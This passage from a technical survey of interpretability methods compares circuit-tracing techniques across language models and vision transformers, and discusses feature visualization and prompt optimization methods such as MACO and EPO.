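where e′ is the later feature's encoder vector. The dot product comes from the weights and is the same for every input. If it is 0.5 and the earlier feature's activation is 4, the contribution is 2. If the earlier feature is inactive, the contribution is zero, but we still know what the connection would do.

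The same calculation with token embeddings shows which tokens directly activate a feature. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests it responds to Polish and similar surnames. Finding this did not require looking at any passages of text. In a blind comparison, the researchers judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder, so the two kinds of features are about equally interpretable.

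A transcoder only approximates the original layer, so researchers who read its weights are reading a different network, and whatever the transcoder gets wrong is missing from the circuit. Connections between features still pass through the residual stream, so interference remains. Turner, Wu and Batson used a transcoder for their own tiny model. Attention also still varies with the input, so when a path goes through a head, its contribution also depends on where that head attends.

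### Training models to be readable

Another option is to change the model before training it. In a bilinear MLP, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input, (w · x)(v · x), with no other nonlinear function. Each output of the layer is then a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, and a matrix can describe it exactly. The eigenvectors of that matrix, which are the directions it only stretches or shrinks, turn the products into squares. In the simplest case,

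x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

so the output is high when the two inputs have the same sign and low when they have opposite signs. For a layer that works directly on pixels, each eigenvector is itself a picture.

In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and colleagues found interpretable eigenvectors in small classifiers of handwritten digits and identified circuits in a small language model from its weights. Their method is one of the few that people have used to read weights in both fields. It only works on models trained with bilinear layers, and its advantage shrinks with depth, because two bilinear layers in a row multiply four inputs at a time and three multiply eight. In a language model, researchers also need to find meaningful directions in the residual stream first, since there are no pixels to look at.

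In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed most of the connections instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple choices between two next tokens, they then looked for the smallest circuit that could still make the choice after they ablated everything else. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same loss.

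One task was to close a string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is active for both kinds of opening mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron in its query-key computation, to determine where to attend, and the second in its output-value computation, to determine what to copy. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

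Gao and colleagues used a second circuit to predict a mistake. To choose between one closing bracket and two, a model has to recognise when it is inside a nested list. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, so two brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. They therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did, even with no parts removed. Ordinary models of similar capability failed in the same way. The circuit had therefore explained behaviour outside the examples used to find it. Building curve detectors by hand had likewise tested an explanation by using it.

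These models are extremely inefficient to train and run. The researchers couldn't get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. They analysed only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Turner, Wu and Batson report that another researcher, Drori, repeated the method and found that the circuits can be small and interpretable without being faithful to how the model computes its answer.

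Sparsity doesn't always reduce performance. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaced each MLP layer with a huge pool of single neurons and a gate that picks eight of them at a time for each token. (The full layer runs several such pools side by side.) The neurons have no nonlinear function of their own. With z as the layer's input, each pool computes

output = Σᵢ gᵢ wᵢ(vᵢ · z)

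where gᵢ is zero for every neuron that the gate didn't pick. Once we know the gate's choices, the layer is just one matrix. For the same amount of computation, models with these layers predicted text better than models with ordinary MLP layers, at sizes of up to four billion weights. Adding a nonlinear function to the neurons made the predictions worse.

There is much less evidence that people can read these models. Schug studied only a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Tokens with similar roles, such as names, tended to use similar sets of neurons. Swapping the gate's choices between two sentences moved the prediction towards the other sentence's answer, but only moderately. No one rated whether individual neurons had clear meanings. The design also shares a limitation with attention, which is that the weights are easy to follow once the gate has chosen, but the choice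 depends on the input. Equal computation also doesn't mean equal training time, because current chips are built for dense matrices.

### Beyond the early layers of InceptionV1

Curves are close to the best case for reading weights in an image network, so it would be unfair to compare these partial successes with the curve circuit alone. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* explains that the Circuits researchers started with those layers partly because they are particularly easy to study. Together, the five layers output 1,056 channels, and the seven modules after them output more than four times as many.

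The most ambitious example from later layers is a circuit for dogs' heads. *Zoom In* describes two pathways across four layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each inhibits the other, and at the end both excite neurons that respond to a head facing either way. The grids still make sense as pictures. For example, neurons for a head joined to a neck get excitation from head detectors only on the side where the head should be. But the researchers noted that other, more direct connections also feed the final neurons, and they left testing their explanation by editing the weights for a later article. The evidence is therefore much weaker than for curves, where they had rebuilt the algorithm.

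Polysemantic neurons cause the same problem in these layers as in a language model. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single grid has to represent 25 possible connections. Even in the early layers, the extra curve detectors from *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* have no channel of their own, so they have no single set of grids to read.

A car detector in module 4c shows how misleading such a weight could be. Its inputs are easy to read, with wheels at the bottom of the grid and windows at the top. In the next layer, however, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Someone who had labelled those neurons "dog" would see from the weights that the car detector excites them, and might conclude that the network treats a car as evidence of a dog.

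## Tracing circuits on particular inputs: images and sentences

Most researchers who look for circuits in a large language model choose a narrow task, run the model on particular inputs and find the parts that affect its answer, rather than starting with its weights. Interference weights cause less trouble this way, because a misleading connection has no effect while the feature it comes from is inactive. But the circuit they find may only apply to inputs like the ones they used.

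### Two sentences that differ in one word

A language model should score "are" above "is" after "The parents", and "is" above "are" after "The parent". Researchers patch single activations from the plural run into the singular run to find out which parts of the model are responsible for this behavior.

Suppose "are" scores 3 points above "is" in the plural run and 3 points below it in the singular run. If patching one MLP layer's output at the noun moves the difference from −3 to +1, that output has restored 4 of the 6 points:

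(patched − singular) / (plural − singular) = (1 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 67%

Researchers repeat this for other parts of the model and keep the ones with large effects. A large model has too many parts to patch one at a time, so researchers often use gradients to estimate all the effects at once.

Text suits this method well. The two openings differ by only one token, and the noun is in the same position in both, so it's clear where to copy each activation. The answer is a single token, so one run is enough to compare the model's scores for "is" and "are". The pair also isolates grammatical number. Any part of the model that only detects that a verb should come next is equally active in both runs, so patching it has no effect. The resulting circuit therefore shows why the model scores "are" above "is" but not why it predicts a verb at all.

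The order of the tokens also helps, because activations at each token can't depend on later tokens, so those at "The" are identical in both runs. In a longer opening, such as "The secretaries near the cars", the difference starts at "secretaries" and has to reach "cars", where the model predicts the verb. Researchers can find where the information moves by patching each position at each layer. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) presents a method that can narrow a circuit down to single attention heads at particular positions.

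### Attribution graphs

A researcher has to know which difference to look for before making a minimal pair. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that needs only one prompt. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on that prompt and how much each contributes to later features and to the answer.

They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature can contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers, instead of just one as in an ordinary transcoder. This shortens the graphs because one feature can replace a chain of similar features in successive layers, though the original model may use the chain. When they replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of their test prompts.

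To match the original model more closely on a particular prompt, they add an error term at every layer and token, equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong there. They also fix the attention weights and the numbers that rescale the activations at their values in the original model. The output is then exactly the same as the original model's, but the error terms guarantee this, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

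With these values fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from tokens, earlier features and error terms. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the group removes the least influential ones. They score a graph's completeness by how much of the input to its important features comes from other features in the graph, rather than from error terms or removed parts. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 scored 0.70 and one with 27 scored 0.58.

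*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". After the researchers grouped related features by hand, the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to raise the score of "Austin". The graph also showed a shortcut to "Austin" that didn't depend on the "Texas" features.

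The group then tested this explanation on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the ones for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. To find features that represent California, they ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model represents the state in an intermediate step, and it agrees with what Arora and colleagues found by changing groups of neurons in Llama.

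A successful intervention is weaker evidence that the whole graph is right. Ameisen and colleagues typically try an intervention at several layers and use the one with the largest effect. They also checked how well the model underlying the graphs predicts the results of interventions. The predicted and actual changes were fairly similar one layer after the intervention, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors grew quickly over further layers. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues replicated and extended the work in a collaboration between five organisations.

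### Errors and missing attention

An error term contributes to later features, but the graph doesn't show what produced the error term. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a request for malware that contained scrambled words. Almost all the nodes on those words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to anything in the request.

Fixing the attention weights also prevents the graph from showing why the model attends to a particular token. One of their prompts mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph only connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer. An induction head, like the one that completes "Anna Petrov", would explain why the model attended to it. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model copied the letter B, but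 not how it had identified 1945 as the right answer.

An attention score depends on two positions, so explaining it requires looking at pairs of features. If each position has about a hundred active features, every two tokens have about 10,000 feature pairs. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for explaining attention through interactions between features and adding the results to attribution graphs.

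### Why images are harder to trace

Researchers have no agreed way to make a change to a photograph of a dog that is as small as changing "parents" to "parent" in a sentence. Replacing the dog with a cat also changes the outline, the fur and the shadows, usually across many patches. Blanking out the dog creates a grey shape unlike anything in the training data, so the model could react to the shape as well as to the missing dog.

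Circuits are also harder to trace in photographs because objects vary in position. A dog can be on any patch, so averaging each patch's activations over many photographs would mix dogs with grass and sky. Sentences that follow a template avoid this problem because the subject is always at the same token position. The difference comes partly from researchers' choice of inputs, since the subject of an ordinary sentence can be anywhere too. Researchers could also draw artificial images with every object in a fixed place, as Cammarata and colleagues did with curves.

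Changes also spread faster in a vision transformer because attention runs in every direction. Changing one patch can affect all the others after a single attention layer, whereas in a left-to-right language model the positions before the change stay identical. This problem comes from the model's design rather than from images, so a text transformer with attention in both directions would share it.

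Kim and colleagues give three further reasons from their work on vision transformers, one of which is the number of tokens. The Dallas prompt has about 10, so a layer can move information between 55 pairs of positions, counting each position paired with itself. A vision transformer with 196 patches and a class token has 38,809 such pairs. A long document would cause the same problem, but researchers mostly trace language models on short prompts.

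They also found many visual features hard to put into words, such as one for the narrow space between two objects, so they often describe features with example patches instead of names. Text features are easier to describe in words, but the descriptions can still be wrong. In prompts about addition, Ameisen and colleagues thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

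Finally, language gives researchers ready-made tasks to study, such as making a verb agree with its subject. An image classifier has only one task, naming the category, and it may reach the same answer through different computations for two photographs of the same category. The restriction to one task comes at least partly from the training objective. A classifier has no output for how many dogs are in a picture, whereas a model such as CLIP could compare the picture with "two dogs" and "three dogs".

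### Following features through a vision transformer

Kim and colleagues avoided some of these problems by ignoring where features are active. In what they call the residual replacement model, a sparse autoencoder describes the residual stream at each layer, and they average each feature's activation over all the patches. They then estimate how much an earlier feature u affects the score through a later feature d:

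importance = (effect of d on the score) × (effect of u on d) × (u − u′)

The score is the chosen category's score minus the average score over all categories, and u′ is the feature's median activation over the dataset. Suppose u is 5 and u′ is 1. If each extra unit of u raises d by 0.5, and each extra unit of d raises the score by 0.3, the importance is 0.3 × 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 0.6. The median replaces a second image, so the method doesn't need a minimal pair. The method starts at the last layer, keeps the features with the largest total importance, and works backwards.

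The circuit traced for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple was limited to three features per layer, or about 30 in all. The early layers mainly had features for green. Features for round shapes appeared in layer 6, features for round fruit in layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smith apples in layer 9. In another traced circuit, a feature that detects the upper half of a curve depended on simpler curve detectors and line detectors, which in turn depended on colour contrast. This circuit was much like the curve circuit that researchers had found by examining InceptionV1's weights, which suggests that the two designs build curve detectors in similar ways.

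Averaging over patches makes a vision transformer's circuit independent of where the object is, roughly as shared weights do in a convolutional network. However, it discards the arrangement of the picture, except where a feature itself represents position. In a sentence, the same averaging would make "dog bites man" hard to tell from "man bites dog". Losing the arrangement matters less for an image classifier, which can often identify an object without using information about what is next to what. The method also accounts for attention only through the gradients, so it doesn't show what individual heads do.

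The best evidence that these circuits matter comes from ablating features for misleading cues. In a circuit for a freight car, the researchers found a feature for graffiti, which often appears on freight cars in ImageNet. They found similar cues in six other categories, using one photograph for each, and ablated the corresponding features. Pictures of the real object then scored higher than pictures with only the cue 90.4% of the time, up from 85.4%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

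### Removing the object from the picture

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) also used paired inputs, matching each photograph with a version in which software had replaced the object with plausible background. They looked for circuits made of connections between attention heads and MLP layers, rather than of features. To test a connection, they replaced the value it carried with its value from the edited picture. If the score for the correct category barely changed, they left the connection out of the circuit and tested the next one.

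To limit the number of tests, the researchers gave all the heads in a layer a single shared input, which leaves about 2,000 connections in a standard ViT-Base. For each category, they used 128 photographs that the full model had classified correctly. Circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections, or about 200, kept nearly perfect accuracy on ViT-Base. Circuits found with gradient estimates needed roughly ten times as many connections to be as accurate.

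Kim and colleagues had also found gradients unreliable in vision transformers. Correcting them raised the faithfulness score of their circuits from 52.2% to 82.3% in CLIP and from 74.2% to 94.1% in a model trained on labels. Better estimates helped Arora and colleagues find smaller circuits in Llama, so language models have this problem too.

The choice of edited picture affects what a circuit can contain. Koalas in ImageNet often appear with eucalyptus, and Kim and colleagues found a eucalyptus feature in their koala circuit. If an edit removes only the koala, the eucalyptus is in both pictures, so patching can't reveal that the model relies on it. Żukowska and colleagues wanted to exclude such background cues, so their circuits show how the model uses the object but may leave out other reasons for its answer.

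Repeating the search with different photographs of the same category gave different circuits. The overlap between two circuits, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either, was usually 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.6, two circuits with 200 connections each would share 150. The researchers suggest that the model has several routes to the same answer. But the overlap increased steadily as the number of photographs rose from 8 to 128, so part of the variation comes from small samples.

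Their closest equivalent to the two sentences about parents is a photograph with and without a word written over it. CLIP often names the word instead of the object, so the researchers know both what changed and what mistake to expect. After finding the connections involved, they weakened the word's effect on them until such mistakes had fallen by about 90%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8% for large words, but from 57.1% to 49.9% for words around the border. The researchers chose the strength to achieve the 90% reduction, so the loss of accuracy is more informative than the reduction itself. Weakening connections outside the circuit in the same way didn't reduce the mistakes until the model's overall performance had become much worse.

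### Whether the scores are comparable

| Study | Parts of the circuit | What happens to the rest | What the score measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, language model | Features on one prompt | Counts as error | How much of the input to important features the graph explains | 0.70 for one graph with 55 nodes |
| Kim and colleagues, vision transformer trained on labels | Features on one image, averaged over patches | Set to its median | How much of the category's score remains, over many circuit sizes | 94.1% |
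| Żukowska and colleagues, ViT-Base | Connections for one category | Set to its value on the edited picture | Accuracy | Nearly perfect with under 10% of connections |

Even the two scores for vision transformers, faithfulness and accuracy, measure different things. Suppose the correct category's score is 12 in the full model, 2 with everything ablated and 7 with only the circuit left. The circuit's faithfulness, as Kim and colleagues define it, is (7 − 2) / (12 − 2), or 50%. If no other category scores above 5, the circuit still gives the right answer, so its accuracy on that image is 100%.

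The 94.1% also summarises circuits of many sizes, up to one that contains every feature, so it isn't the score of the small apple circuit. Randomly chosen features score 30.2% on the same scale. Circuit sizes are just as hard to compare, because a connection in Żukowska and colleagues' circuits carries everything that one attention head or MLP layer sends to a later part of the model, which could include many features. So 200 connections in a vision transformer aren't equivalent to the roughly 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed for subject–verb agreement in Llama.

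The replacement values also matter. When researchers patch in activations from "The parent", everything except the number of the noun stays nearly the same, and the circuit only has to restore the choice between two verbs. When they set features to their medians, the circuit has to provide enough information to identify one category among 1,000. The circuit for the sentence may therefore be smaller because the test is easier, rather than because the model is simpler.

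The studies also differ in how fully they explain a circuit. Cammarata and colleagues were able to rebuild InceptionV1's curve detectors by hand, but none of the circuits traced in this section has been rebuilt this way. Żukowska and colleagues identify which connections matter but not what information each one carries. Kim and colleagues' diagrams show recognisable features, but only for one image at a time. Lindsey and colleagues also explain single prompts, and they deliberately don't score their simplified diagrams, because the diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts.

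A circuit for one prompt may not apply to another, even if the answer is the same. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Kim and colleagues had a similar concern that an image model may process photographs of the same category through different circuits.

A fairer comparison could use photographs with a word written in a fixed place. Changing "orange" to "mask" would alter only a few patches and give CLIP two specific answers to choose between, as "are" and "is" do for a language model. Researchers could look for the same kind of connections in both models and measure how much of the preference for one answer over the other each circuit keeps on new pairs. This would put the scores on the same scale, though a circuit for reading a word in a photograph might have little in common with one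 for recognising a dog.

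## Optimizing an input to show a feature: pictures and text

Researchers tracing a circuit need an input that activates the relevant features, and they usually take one from a dataset or write it themselves. Feature visualization instead uses optimization to find an input that activates a chosen neuron or direction as strongly as possible. The method worked early on for InceptionV1, but it failed for years on language models and is still uncommon there.

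In both cases the aim is to find

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

where a(x) is the activation, R(x) is a penalty that grows as the input x becomes less natural, and λ determines how much the penalty counts. "Argmax" means the input with the highest total. The target a(x) can also be the score of an output, such as an image label or a next token.

### Starting from noise

The method in *Feature Visualization* starts with an image of random noise. It uses backpropagation, which normally calculates how to adjust a network's weights, to calculate how the feature's activation depends on each pixel. It then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation and repeats the process with the new image, leaving the weights unchanged.

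When optimizing a picture to show a label, raising the label's score works better than raising its probability, because the probability can also rise when other labels' scores fall. If two labels have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88%. Lowering the second score to −2 raises this to 98% without making the picture look any more like the first label. Optimizing through the function that turns scores into probabilities may also be harder.

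Unconstrained optimization mostly produces noise and fine patterns that the network responds to strongly but that don't occur in photographs. Nobody fully understands why, but part of the cause seems to be how convolutional networks shrink images. The filters in InceptionV1's first layer are 7 pixels wide and move two pixels at a time, so the pixels along each row alternate between being covered by four filter positions and by three. This produces a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which the optimization can copy into the image.

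One remedy is to penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, or to blur the image a little at every step. This removes noise but also weakens edges, which may be what the neuron detects. Another is to shift, rotate or resize the image slightly at random before each step. This favours shapes that are still recognizable after moving a few pixels, such as a dog's snout, over patterns that only work when every pixel is in the right place.

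A learned prior is a much stronger constraint. For example, researchers can train a second network to generate realistic images and search only among the images it can produce. The results are the most lifelike, but it's hard to tell whether a detail comes from the network under study or from the generator.

*Feature Visualization* also has the program adjust waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the whole picture to fine ones that repeat every few pixels. The program adjusts a number z for each wave and multiplies it by a weight w, smaller for finer waves, to set the wave's strength. A gradient step on z then changes that strength w² times as much as a step on the strength itself would. If w is 1 for a broad wave and 0.1 for a fine one, the fine wave builds up 100 times more slowly under the same gradient. It can still appear if successive steps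 keep strengthening it, so this method preserves real edges better than blurring does.

Even a clean picture shows only one way to activate a neuron. The first picture for unit 4a:143 of InceptionV1 looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The researchers then optimized several pictures together, with a penalty for similarity between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, which suggested that the unit mainly detects the texture of fur. Dataset examples, including a spoon with a similar colour and texture, supported this.

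### Fixing the frequencies for deeper networks

This method works on older networks such as VGG, but it fails on modern ResNets and vision transformers no matter how many random shifts and rotations researchers add. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, generated ten pictures for each of a vision transformer's 1,000 labels and compared them with ImageNet photographs. The pictures had far more energy at high spatial frequencies, which carry fine detail. Earlier attempts to slow the growth of these frequencies during optimization had only delayed the problem.

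Their method, MACO, limits the fine waves directly. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks lie. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet and optimizes only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

where r contains the magnitudes, φ the phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. Fixing the magnitudes costs little, since people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO needs no penalty R and no λ. It also needs only two random changes at each step, cropping and added noise, instead of about a dozen.

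Fel and colleagues made 500 pictures with MACO and 500 with the older method, then tested them on six other classifiers. For pictures made from a ResNet, these classifiers assigned the intended label 82–97% of the time with MACO and 20–64% with the older method. For pictures made from a standard vision transformer, the ranges were 48–84% and 25–62%. In a study with 174 people, MACO's pictures also made it easier to predict which images activate a unit most strongly.

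When Fel and colleagues left out the cropping and noise, the label's score more than doubled, from about 5 to 11.7, but the pictures looked less like photographs of the category. They also acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from the frequencies of natural images to reveal a misleading cue. For instance, MACO can't show an unusually fine texture at full strength, even if the network relies on it.

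### Sampling images instead of finding the best one

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a single optimized image is the wrong goal, because the image with the highest activation may be very unlike the images that usually activate a feature. They propose to sample many images from a distribution q that stays as close as possible to the distribution p of natural images, while keeping the average activation above a chosen level m:

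minimize KL(q‖p), subject to E_q[s(x)] ≥ m

Here s(x) is the activation, E_q is the average over q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The solution is

q(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and β increases with the required activation.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 on the 1% of photographs that show an empty tennis court, 6 on the 0.1% that show a court with a ball, and 0 on everything else. The sampled images would then divide as follows:

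| β | Other images | Empty court | Court with a ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 51% | 28% | 21% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 15% | 84% |

Zhou and colleagues found a feature for which images sampled at low activations mostly showed green surfaces and court markings, while those sampled at high activations contained a tennis ball. Maximizing the feature's activation would likely show only the ball.

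A related criticism applies to dataset searches. If researchers keep every photograph that activates a feature above some threshold, most will often be barely above it, so a small change in the threshold can change what the feature appears to mean. If they keep only the top few, they see the extremes of one particular dataset.

The group drew the samples with a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. At each step, they also pushed the image towards a higher activation. The diffusion model is a learned prior, so the earlier concern about generators applies here too. When the researchers replaced it with one trained only on faces, an automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48.

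They tested the method on 100 features that a transcoder had learned from a convolutional network in the DINOv3 family. Four people and two AI models looked at sets of four images and rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set showed a common concept. All six gave the sampled images a higher average than the images labelled MACO, but the size of the difference varied widely. One person's averages were 2.90 for the sampled images and 2.77 for MACO, while another's were 3.57 and 1.02. The group's appendix describes MACO as optimizing pixels directly, but Fel and colleagues' method doesn't do that, so the original method might have done better.

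Zhou and colleagues then used their sampler to compare 100 random neurons with 100 random dictionary features from the same network. GPT-5.4 scored the images, giving a 3 or 4 to 74% of the features and 28% of the neurons. Colin and colleagues' participants also found dictionary directions clearer than neurons, so a difference in this direction is plausible. The size of the difference is uncertain because one AI model gave all the scores and no person checked them.

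### Why the procedure fails on text

Text is harder to optimize than pictures because of the input, not the transformer. Fel and colleagues optimized pictures to show features in vision transformers, and text is difficult to optimize even in older kinds of network.

A program can change an image gradually because making a pixel slightly brighter still produces an image, but there are no intermediate steps between one token and another. A program can instead follow the gradient on the numbers in a token's embedding, but the result generally lies between the embeddings of real tokens, or far from all of them, so no text could produce it. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) found an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 (an angle of about 76 degrees) between their optimized embeddings and the nearest real word. Replacing each optimized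 embedding with that of its nearest word therefore changes the input a great deal, and the high activation can disappear.

The alternative is to search among real tokens, but there are too many combinations to try. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁵⁶ possible 12-token prompts. Even a search for the best single-token replacement in one such prompt would have to test about 603,000 options, which would take ten minutes at 1,000 prompts per second.

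Replacing one token can also change what the other tokens mean. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a program had to rewrite a sentence in a story about a politician's healthcare plan so that a language model would be more likely to call the plan "rash". The program wrote a nonsensical sentence containing "shingles", which made "rash" more likely as the name of a skin condition.

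Sometimes no single token replacement helps, even though two together would. If a useful word consists of two tokens, inserting only the first may produce gibberish without raising the activation, and a program that accepts only improvements would then never add the second. With pixels, by contrast, the program changes the whole image a little at every step.

### Mixing words and then separating them

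Poerner and colleagues got around the problem by letting each position hold a mixture of words during the search. The network receives the average of all the word embeddings, weighted by probabilities p, and the program adjusts these probabilities by following the gradient. On its own this tends to end in a blend that matches no word. They therefore used a technique called Gumbel-softmax:

p′ = softmax[(log p + g) / τ]

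where g is random noise and τ is a temperature that falls during the search. Leaving out the noise, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.97, 0.03 and 0.0001 at a temperature of 0.2, so one word ends up with nearly all the weight. The noise gives other words a chance to win, in proportion to their probabilities.

One test of input optimization on text used Imaginet, which contains two recurrent networks (an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time). Both networks read photo captions, but one learned to predict the next word and the other learned to predict visual features of the scene. In both, the optimized five-word inputs activated neurons significantly more strongly than the best sequences from the captions did. For one neuron in the visual network, the best caption text was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", which produced an activation of 48. The optimized input,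 "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", produced 64 (the misspelling comes from the model's vocabulary).

The optimized inputs for the visual network rarely contained words such as "a" or "to". The inputs for the next-word network sometimes had such words just before the predicted word, as in "stares to their", which leads to "left". This difference wasn't visible in the captions themselves because they contain such words anyway. Both networks have the same design and read the same text, so the training objective is probably the cause. However, Poerner and colleagues inferred the pattern from examples and didn't count how often it occurred.

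The approach didn't carry over easily to transformers. *What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) adapted feature visualization to BERT, a language model from Google. According to *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024), Bäuerle and Wexler's attempts with Gumbel-softmax were unsuccessful.

### Replacing one token at a time

Thompson and colleagues kept real tokens throughout the search and used gradients only to suggest replacements. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization or EPO, maximizes

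L(t) = f(t) − λC(t)

C(t) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where f(t) is the activation on a prompt t of n tokens. C(t), the cross-entropy, is low when a language model finds each token likely after the ones before it. It serves as the penalty for unnatural text. The right λ differs from neuron to neuron, so the program works on eight prompts at once, each with its own λ.

To suggest replacements, it treats the effect of a swap as if the activation changed in a straight line:

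change in activation ≈ (new embedding − old embedding) · gradient

One calculation gives this estimate for every token at every position. Each round then has three steps:

1. For each position, the program keeps the 512 tokens with the most promising estimates.
2. It makes 32 new versions of each prompt, replacing one randomly chosen position in each with a token from that position's list.
3. It runs the model on all 256 versions and keeps the best one for each λ.

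Every 30 rounds, the program discards all but one prompt and continues from that one, which helps it escape dead ends. After 300 rounds it has tried 76,800 prompts, about an eighth of the number needed to test every single-token replacement in one 12-token prompt.

One neuron in the language model Pythia-12B responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Using EPO, the researchers found that it responds even more strongly to odd combinations such as "ie example, if", and also responds to the misspelling "exmaple". Among prompts with a cross-entropy of 4, which is close to the average for ordinary text, the optimized ones produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than any they found in 500 million tokens of the model's training data.

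The search is unreliable, though. In 60 runs from different random prompts, the highest activation for this neuron varied from 2.4 to 10.2. The neuron also has several meanings at activations below 5, and someone who looked only at the prompts that activate it most would miss them.

EPO reached the highest activations for random directions in the residual stream when any prompt was allowed. When Thompson and colleagues counted only more fluent prompts, those with a cross-entropy below 6, the best examples from 100 million tokens of ordinary text produced slightly higher activations than EPO.

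### Success rates and the cost of fluency

*ContextBench* gives a more favourable result for fluent prompts. Graham and colleagues tested 205 dictionary entries that sparse autoencoders had learned from the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. EPO's prompts activated 95.1% of the entries more strongly than the best known dataset example did. GPT-4o's prompts did so for only 17.3%, even though it was given the dataset examples and a description of each entry.

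A cross-entropy limit of 9 is much looser than 6, because a typical token has a probability of about 1 in 8,100 at 9 and about 1 in 400 at 6. The two studies used different language models to calculate the probabilities, so the limits aren't strictly comparable, but some of EPO's success may come from prompts that Thompson and colleagues would have excluded. They also tested random directions, which are less likely than dictionary entries to correspond to something a short text can express.

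Graham and colleagues also tested two versions of EPO meant to make several changes at once. In one, GPT-4o suggests new prompts every 50 rounds, based on the current ones. In the other, the program keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation, and a second language model rewrites most of the rest. The first version beat ordinary EPO on 57% of the entries and the second on 60%, so the gains are modest.

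Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, questioned whether the fluency penalty is useful. They added penalties of increasing strength to a simpler token-swapping method, which is EPO with a single prompt and no penalty. On 50 mostly difficult dictionary entries from Gemma 2 2B, stronger penalties led to lower activations. A moderate penalty didn't make the prompts clearer to three human raters. However, the raters had already seen explanations of the entries, so they judged whether the prompts matched a known pattern rather than whether a person could discover the pattern from them.

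The gradient estimates were also noisy. Suggested replacements with larger estimated improvements were hardly more likely to improve the prompt, though they accounted for most of the largest improvements. Replacing one word with another is a large change, and the gradient gives a linear approximation that is good only for small ones.

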